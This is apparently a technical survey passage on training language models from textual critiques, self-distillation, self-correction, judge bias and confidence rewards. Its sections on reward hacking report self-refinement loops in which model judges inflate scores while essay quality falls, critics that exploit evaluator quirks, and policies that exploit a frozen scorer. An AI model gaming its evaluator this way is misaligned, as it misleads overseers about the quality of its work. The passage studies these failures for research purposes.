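$$\sum_{t} \delta_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

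Here $\delta_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and the gradient is the direction that makes that token more probable. In practice, PPO also passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens, since an early choice may have led to a later mistake.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, Text2Grad solved an average of 66.1% of problems on four sets of short programming tasks. PPO with a single reward per answer solved 62.5%, and the untrained model solved 61.1%. Text2Grad's lead over PPO ranged from 0.6 to 5.8 points across the four sets. On summaries, Text2Grad scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 0.262 for PPO.

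The reward model often disagrees with GPT-4o about which tokens are bad. On code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor were also poor according to GPT-4o, and it caught 71% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked. On UltraFeedback, a set of general questions, the figures were only 46% and 22%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a bad token does less harm than penalizing a good one, but 46% is poor by that standard. Human annotators agreed with the labels more often, in 82% to 94% of cases. Text2Grad still beat PPO by 34.7% to 32.4% on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges answers to general questions.

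### Self-distillation: the same model with and without the critique

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), which is usually larger. Self-distillation uses a single model for both roles. Only the teacher has the critique in its prompt, so the student can learn from the teacher even though their weights are the same.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the teacher write a new answer. The policy answers a question $x_0$, and a judge criticizes the answer. The question, the answer and the critique together form a longer prompt $x_1$, from which the policy writes a revision $y_1$. The update then raises or lowers the probability of that revision given the original question:

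$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot|x_1)}\Big[\big(R(x_0,y_1)-\bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\Big]$$

$R$ is the reward for the revision, and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Comparing revisions with first attempts lets the model learn from the revisions even when the critique makes all of them correct. If only a quarter of the first attempts were correct, each correct revision gets an advantage of +0.75. Comparing the revisions with one another would give them all an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them.

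Strictly, the formula should also weight each revision by $\pi(y_1|x_0)/\pi(y_1|x_1)$, because the revisions come from a different prompt. That ratio is a product over every token in the answer, so it can become extremely large or small. Song and colleagues found that leaving it out made the update somewhat biased but training much more stable.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, its first-attempt accuracy was 5.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO and 80.2% after self-distillation. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both the first attempt and a second attempt, with the same critiques in the prompt, reached only 35.2%. That policy got better at using a critique, but the skill did not carry over to questions without one. On the competition problems of MATH500, self-distillation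 had a much smaller advantage over GRPO, at 54.8% compared with 52.6%.

Song and colleagues also trained the policy to predict the judge's critique, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts. This scored even higher on the puzzles (88.0%) and on MATH500 (56.7%), although it does not train the model to produce the revision from the question alone.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, skip the revision altogether. Their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), keeps the first answer and recalculates the probability of each of its tokens with the feedback in the prompt. The loss to minimize is

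$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The left-hand distribution is the student's prediction for the next token and the right-hand one is the teacher's. The loss is zero when they match at every position. "Stopgrad" means that the update treats the teacher as fixed. Otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

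Minimizing this loss amounts to giving every possible next token its own advantage:

$$A_t(\text{token})=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.1 with it. Its advantage is then log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. A closing bracket whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7 gets about +1.9. Tokens that the feedback does not affect get advantages near zero, so the update changes the mistake and leaves most of the answer alone.

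The feedback in these experiments consisted of error messages and failed tests from running the code, plus one of the model's own successful answers to the same problem if it had found any. On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

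SDPO works only if the model can interpret the feedback. It outperformed GRPO only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also has to change slowly. When the teacher was the current model, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and one that followed the student but stayed close to its starting point reached 50.6%.

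When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's failed answer to the teacher's prompt, the teacher tended to repeat the same approach, and the student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

### Why a fixed critic goes stale

As an agent improves, it makes different mistakes. An agent new to a shopping website may need to learn how to use the search box, while a trained one may pick the right product in the wrong size. A critic that still gives beginner's advice no longer helps the trained agent, and following that advice may make the agent perform worse.

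Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the critic alongside the policy. In their method, ECHO, the policy attempts a task and the environment's official evaluator scores the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The policy tries again with each critique, and the evaluator scores the new attempts. GRPO then updates both models, rewarding the policy for high scores and the critic for the improvement each critique produced.

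The critic's reward for moving the score from $s_o$ to $s_r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}$$

This gives more credit for improvements near the top, where mistakes are harder to find. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29.

The tests covered online shopping, household tasks, simulated science experiments and question answering with search. Average scores were as follows:

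| Model | GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | Co-evolving critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

With a frozen critic, both models did slightly worse on average than with no critic. The drop was largest on the science tasks, where Qwen3-4B scored 68.6 with a frozen critic and 79.1 with plain GRPO. This comparison does not isolate the effect of staleness, because the critic starts from the same base model as the policy and, if frozen, never learns to criticize. The training curves for the shopping task are more specific evidence of staleness, because the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. As expected, the critiques on that task also changed. General advice fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, and precise comments on individual errors rose from 13% to 42%.

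ECHO uses the official task scores to reward both the policy and the critic. The critic's prompt also includes the score, with an instruction to treat it as absolutely correct, and the critic's job is to explain it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scores are biased or noisy, the critic may learn to exploit the evaluator's quirks and the policy may inherit the problem.

Kim and colleagues replaced official scores with a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scores each critique from 1 to 10 on whether it found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved. Three rounds of alternating updates to the critic and writer raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72. Training the critic only once, against the original writer, raised it to 75.96. The reported error margins cover repeated sampling from the same trained model, not variation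 between training runs. But in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human readers preferred the writing of the model trained with alternating updates 36 times and the other model's 5 times.

A further test supports the idea that a critic should suit the model it advises. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each for a different writer model, and then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B added 3.63 points, the one for Qwen3-4B added 2.75, and the one for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model added 2.29.

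### What text carries and a number loses

A critique can explain where an error is, what caused it and how to fix it, whereas a reward of 0 records only that the attempt failed. This extra information matters in training. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge's critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse on logic puzzles and mathematics.

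Text2Grad's rewards show where an error is, but not what caused it or how to fix it. In one programming task, the code had to test whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The critique identified the two missing checks, but the policy received only −1 on the faulty lines and positive rewards elsewhere, so it still had to find the right code by sampling. Song and colleagues object that such methods end up with the same kind of numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning.

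Writing a critique first made GPT-4o's phrase labels more useful for training. When it labelled phrases for Text2Grad without first reasoning in words, the policy's average on the programming tests fell from 66.1% to 59.2%, below the untrained model's score.

SDPO can also preserve the fix, because the feedback raises the probability of the tokens that should replace the wrong ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested how much this detail matters by averaging all the advantages in an answer into one number. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's, so the feedback had helped both by giving a better overall judgement of each answer and by showing which tokens to change.

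Textual feedback is more detailed than a reward based on tests, but the reward does not depend on the model's understanding of the feedback. SDPO's loss contains no reward, so a model that misreads an error message trains itself on the misreading. Adding GRPO's advantages to SDPO's helped Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the comparison, considerably, but slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B.

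## When self-critique rewards the wrong thing

In most of the experiments above, an answer key, a test or a stronger model helped the critic. Without that help, a critic can miss faults and object to sound work. It can also favour its own answers, raise its scores as the text gets worse, or reward style over content. Each of these mistakes can then enter an agent's memory or weights.

### Missing real faults and inventing false ones

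Noticing that an answer is bad and explaining what is wrong with it are separate skills. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models on human examples of summarizing a passage, judging whether a summary had flaws, and criticizing it. They then compared three ways of choosing between two answers from the same model:

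1. Pick one at random.
2. Pick the one that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
3. Have the model criticize both, and pick the one whose critique human readers find less serious.

On summaries, selecting by the model's ratings gave better answers than selecting by its critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. They also mention that the ratings may instead reflect cues such as writing style, which can predict a flaw without identifying it. Ratings also did better on 3-SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

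Readers found the deliberate flaw in a misleading summary 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The critiques helped the model itself less, since revising with a critique beat revising without one only for the larger models, and only when the system chose the best of several critiques.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their reasoning with no outside feedback. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

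| Model | Task | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common-sense multiple choice | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Common-sense multiple choice | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key helped mainly by protecting right answers from revision. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K than wrong answers to right ones. Llama 2 70B did worst on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions, the key also gives a strong hint, since a request to try again rules out the model's first choice.

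Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains came from weak first prompts. In Self-Refine's task of writing text under given constraints, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With the original first prompt, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

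Newer models do better, especially when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models one chance to revise. The tasks included SAT (logical formulas like those in 3-SAT), BBEH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The last two columns show the percentage of all questions on which the revision fixed or spoiled the answer:

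| Model | Task | First answer | Revised answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
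| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On SAT, a model can check whether each part of the formula holds, so it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. The model initially got 13.5% of the answers right, then changed nearly two thirds of those (8.5 points) to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had so many wrong answers to change, which looks more like guessing again than recognizing errors. The experiment also did not compare revision with sampling more answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt.

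Asking a model to criticize its own work can also prompt unnecessary changes. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives one-word clues to a set of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. None of the other four models did worse after revising.

Long proofs are harder to check than SAT formulas. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematics experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and 29 models then graded them. The published averages imply that GPT-5 accepted about 94% of the correct steps and caught about 79% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44%, and Llama-3.3-70B caught about 10%. The weaker critics accepted nearly everything, so rewards based on their verdicts would barely distinguish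 a sound proof from a faulty one. More reasoning before the verdict helped, but a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from a small open model did not.

Models also miss errors they are able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. If the user's message claims that 1 + 1 = 3, a model typically corrects it. If the claim is in the model's own response, the model often stops there. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as

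$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% in its own response has a blind spot of 0.75, the proportional drop from the first rate to the second. The average was 0.645 across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely show a writer correcting a mistake partway through.

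Most of these errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as somebody else's work should therefore help a little, but models still miss most natural errors.

### Favouring its own work

A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sought to distinguish these explanations using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without labels showing which model wrote each one. The models judged each pair twice, once in each order, because order can affect a judge's choice.

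Most of the judges' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, preferred its own answer on MATH500 and exactly one of the two answers was right, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often. This is a problem for self-training, because a judge most needs to catch the errors that remain.

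These figures do not show that the model favours an answer *because* it wrote it, since a question that is hard to answer may also be hard to judge. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should vote for either wrong answer about equally often.

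On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 28.3%, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Asking the judge to reason before voting did not reliably help, and it seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that such reasoning clearly helped, but they did not use this control.

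*Hard2Verify* reports results consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so those errors may have been harder to see. Whether the cause is bias or difficulty, the immediate damage to an agent learning from its own verdicts is the same, but the remedy differs. If difficulty is the main cause, switching to another judge of similar ability will fix only a small part of the problem.

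Repeated refinement can increase the bias in a model's scores of its own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) examined a loop like Self-Refine's that accepts a revision only if the model's own feedback rates it higher than the previous version. The study measured how far the model's scores were from estimates of true quality, and whether the errors leaned in one direction. These estimates came mostly from automatic comparisons with reference texts, though one experiment used a single human annotator. The model's scores became more inflated over successive rounds.

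Keeping the highest-scoring draft selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for quality, so some inflation would appear even if the judge had no preference for its own work. Suppose every draft has a true quality of 6, and the judge independently scores each one 1 point too high or 1 point too low with equal probability. The first draft scores 6 on average. If the loop makes four revisions and keeps the highest-scoring version, that version scores 7 unless all five scores were too low, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Its average score is therefore about 6.94, although it is no better than the first draft.

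### Scores that rise while quality falls

In the example above, quality stays the same, but it can also fall while the scores stay high, as Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One model served as both judge and author, with a different prompt for each role. The judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The author then rewrote the essay using the comments and scores. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

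The human standard came from 23 paid readers with a background in the humanities, who used the same scoring guide. Three of them read each version, and none read two versions from the same series. Pan and colleagues also used an "offline" judge, the same model scoring each version in a fresh conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did. In the last round, the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

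Pan and colleagues tested the effect of shared context by showing the judge and the author either one or three previous rounds, in all four combinations. When both saw the same history, the judge's scores diverged clearly from the readers', and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Shared context therefore seemed to matter more than the amount of context, although 23 essays per combination are too few to show that the gap had disappeared.

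"Reward hacking" usually refers to training, in which weight updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can also happen during refinement, where the model's weights stay fixed and the essay shifts toward whatever the judge rewards. In each round, the author receives the judge's comments in its prompt and rewrites the latest version to satisfy them. If the judge rewards vivid detail, the author can add more every round, and the judge can keep approving even after human readers find the essay overwritten.

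The shared conversation seems to have distorted the judgement. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles share blind spots because they run on the same model, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The offline judge was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Scoring each draft in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution, but the evidence for it comes from one task and two older OpenAI models.

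A self-critique loop can also stop making progress. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the later revisions mostly reworded existing content. A single checking step in the third round increased the amount of new content again.

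### Rewarding style, length and assurance

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites several studies in which the length of an answer or its position in the prompt affected a model's judgement. An influential early evaluation, which the survey by Chen and colleagues summarizes, found that model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but still favoured long answers. Training can exploit even a small preference like this. If the rollouts in a GRPO group are equally good and the judge gives a slight bonus for length, the longest ones get the positive advantages.

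Refinement often improves the surface of a text more than its content. The same survey describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original. It also moved drafts toward the revising model's usual way of writing instead of correcting their particular faults. Similarly, in the essay experiment, grammar was the only category in which human readers kept seeing improvement.

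Self-distillation can have the same problem, because the extra information in the prompt can change the teacher's style as well as the content of its answers. According to one analysis in the survey, the training signal fell mainly on tokens that affect style. The teacher wrote shorter, more direct text, and the student's responses could become so short that training broke down.

A confident tone can also hide a gap in the argument. Pandit and colleagues looked at cases where Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted proof steps that human graders had rejected. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 cited a well-known theorem but left out one of the cases. Both steps read like normal parts of a proof. Outside mathematics, Chen and colleagues report that twelve leading models were also too optimistic when they judged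 the soundness of 1,099 research proposals, compared with the reviewers' scores.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The usual defence of self-critique is that recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. The generation-verification gap measures this advantage. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define it for a model judging its own answers as

$$\Delta = U_{SV}-U_G$$

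where $U_G$ is the chance that the model's answer is right and $U_{SV}$ is the chance that its verdict on that answer is right.

A large gap between a model's accuracy at judging its answers and its accuracy at answering does not guarantee a useful critic. If a model answers 10% of questions correctly and rejects all its own answers, 90% of its verdicts are right. The gap is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the verdicts are all the same, so they cannot help anyone choose an answer. For questions in which a user proposes the answer, Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. Applied here, that correction would leave 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

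One study trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts to see how the gap between recognizing a fact and stating it develops. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts made them much worse at stating the original facts, while their ability to recognize those facts declined more slowly. When training replaced an old fact with a new one, the models stated the new one but often accepted both as true, so a critic in that state would approve an outdated answer.

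Large commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, but when shown a score, it accepted a correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. It could neither state nor recognize older or more obscure facts, such as some winning lottery numbers. For widely covered facts such as recent share prices, it did both well, and the gap between stating and recognizing nearly closed. The gap is therefore widest for facts that a model has partly learned. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve overall accuracy at either task. The candidate answers in these tests came from outside the model, and a model's own plausible errors may be harder for it to reject.

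On proofs too, Pandit and colleagues found that for most problems a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model can be better at checking than at solving by this measure and still miss most of the mistakes. If six of ten steps are right, a critic that accepts all ten grades 60% correctly, which equals the share of correct steps. Catching just one of the four errors raises its score to 70%.

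In computation, the case for a gap between generating and checking is strongest when a solution is hard to find but a simple procedure can check it, as with SAT. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap is even larger in creative work, because a writer has to find something both good and new, while a reader only has to judge it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite when many answers are acceptable. A writer needs only one of them, but a judge has to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones that may be very similar. Creative tasks usually have many acceptable answers, so the informal argument does not establish that the gap is larger there.

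Models' advantage at judging answers over generating them can disappear when the judge has to write its own standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from listing every acceptable answer. Making the list is a form of generation, and a model can leave out valid answers without detecting the omission. The paper also cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which models were better at writing checks for software than at judging which checks were correct.

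Writing a critique is also a form of generation. A model that can tell which of two answers is better may still not be able to find the fault and describe it, as Saunders and colleagues saw with summaries. If a model is better at judging answers than at writing them, that is therefore better evidence for using it to choose between answers than for trusting its explanation of what is wrong.

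## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

A confidence reward comes from the probabilities that the model already produces for every possible next token, so it takes almost no extra computation, and the model does not have to write a judgement of its work. Unlike voting, it also works on essays and code.

He et al. trace the idea to entropy minimization in classification. Suppose an image classifier has a few labelled photographs of cats and dogs and thousands of unlabelled ones. If cats look alike and dogs look alike, the photographs form two clusters, and a good boundary runs through the gap between them. A boundary through the middle of a cluster leaves many photographs with predictions near 50:50, so training the classifier to make confident predictions on the unlabelled photographs pushes the boundary into the gap.

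The classifier learns from the labelled photographs which cluster is which. A language model trained only on its own confidence has no such labels, so its preferences must already be mostly right for the training to work. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) that the method reverses a common practice in reinforcement learning, which is to reward *higher* entropy so that the policy keeps trying new actions.

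### Five measures of confidence

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability the model gives token $v$ at position $t$, given the prompt and the response so far. The response has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens.

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$ | The distributions are far from uniform |
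| Token-level entropy (negative) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$ | Each distribution is concentrated on one token |
| Trajectory-level entropy (negative) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ln p_t(y_t)$ | The tokens in the response were likely ones, on average |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_{t}p_t(y_t)$ | The response as a whole was likely |
| Top-two gap | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(p_t^{\text{first}}-p_t^{\text{second}}\big)$ | The most likely token is far ahead of the runner-up |

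Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that only some of these measures depend on which token the model drew. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 but draws another with a probability of 0.01, self-certainty, token-level entropy and the top-two gap at that position are the same as if it had drawn the likely token. But trajectory-level entropy and sequence probability fall sharply.

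Sequence probability also depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. Trajectory-level entropy instead averages the tokens' log probabilities, which gives −0.105 for both.

The published versions differ. Agarwal and colleagues originally summed the entropies or log-probabilities without dividing by $T$, which penalizes long responses. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added the division to trajectory-level entropy. RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback), which introduced the top-two gap as a reward, measures that gap only over the tokens of the final answer. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), RLSF then uses the scores to pair confident responses with less confident ones as preference data.

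### When the measures disagree

Different measures of confidence need not rank responses in the same order, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns. A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to show this. Consider two possible next-token distributions, A and B:

| | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | |
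| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.79 | A |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 | 1.27 | B |
| Top-two gap | 0.80 | 0 | A |

The entropies, with natural logarithms, are

$$H(A)=-(0.85\ln 0.85+3\times 0.05\ln 0.05)=0.59$$
$$H(B)=-(2\times 0.49\ln 0.49+2\times 0.01\ln 0.01)=0.79$$

and the self-certainties are

$$SC(A)=-\tfrac14(\ln 3.4+3\ln 0.2)=0.90$$
$$SC(B)=-\tfrac14(2\ln 1.96+2\ln 0.04)=1.27$$

In A, one token is clearly the most likely, while in B two tokens are tied. A reward based on entropy is higher for A, as expected, but self-certainty is higher for B.

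The reason is that the two formulas weight tokens differently. Entropy multiplies each logarithm by the token's own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so very unlikely tokens affect it strongly, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Suppose the two unlikely tokens in B fall from 0.01 to 0.001 and the other two rise to 0.499. The model is just as undecided between the two likely tokens as before, but self-certainty nearly doubles, from 1.27 to 2.42, while entropy only falls from 0.79 to 0.71.

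This matters more in a real model. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so its most likely token has a weight of only about 1/150,000 in the average at each position. Self-certainty therefore mainly measures how close to zero the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are. It can also reach much higher values than in the example. Jin and colleagues recorded an average of about 24 early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

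Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, describe self-certainty as "mode-seeking" (favouring a single peak) and entropy as "mode-covering", but the example suggests the opposite. The two measures are functionally similar, according to He and colleagues. This is partly true, since Zhang and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that rewarding confidence by either measure lowers the policy's entropy. But GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so the choice of measure can still change which rollouts it reinforces.

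### Intuitor

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, devised self-certainty as a way to choose among several finished answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, then made it the only reward in a training method called Intuitor. They chose it partly because earlier work had found it less biased toward long responses than entropy or perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the tokens in a text. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH:

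1. Sample seven responses from the current policy to each of 128 problems.
2. Calculate the self-certainty of each response, averaged over all its tokens.
3. Use these scores as the rewards in a GRPO update, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.005$.
4. Repeat with the updated policy, which now both writes and scores the responses.

Suppose a group has four responses with self-certainties of 24.1, 24.2, 24.3 and 24.6. The mean is 24.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update makes the last response more likely and the first two less likely, whether or not any of them is correct. If every response in a group is wrong, correct-answer rewards produce no update, but Intuitor still reinforces the most confident response.

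Using the current policy as the scorer is important, because the policy learned to exploit a frozen one.

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with GRPO using correct answers and with GRPO using majority voting. LiveCodeBench tests code writing, CRUXEval asks what a short Python function will return, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
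|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| GRPO, correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |

Intuitor substantially improved the model on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, but did worse than both versions of GRPO. It trailed GRPO with correct answers by 3.4 points on GSM8K and 2.4 points on MATH500 (12 of 500 questions). On MMLU-Pro, it barely improved on the untrained model. Doubling the group size to 14 raised Intuitor's scores to 81.4% on GSM8K and 64.4% on MATH500, so noisy advantages in small groups may explain part of the shortfall.

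Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came at the start. After ten updates, Intuitor reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, ahead of GRPO's 75.8% and 59.6% at the same point. Intuitor's scores were slightly lower after all 58 updates.

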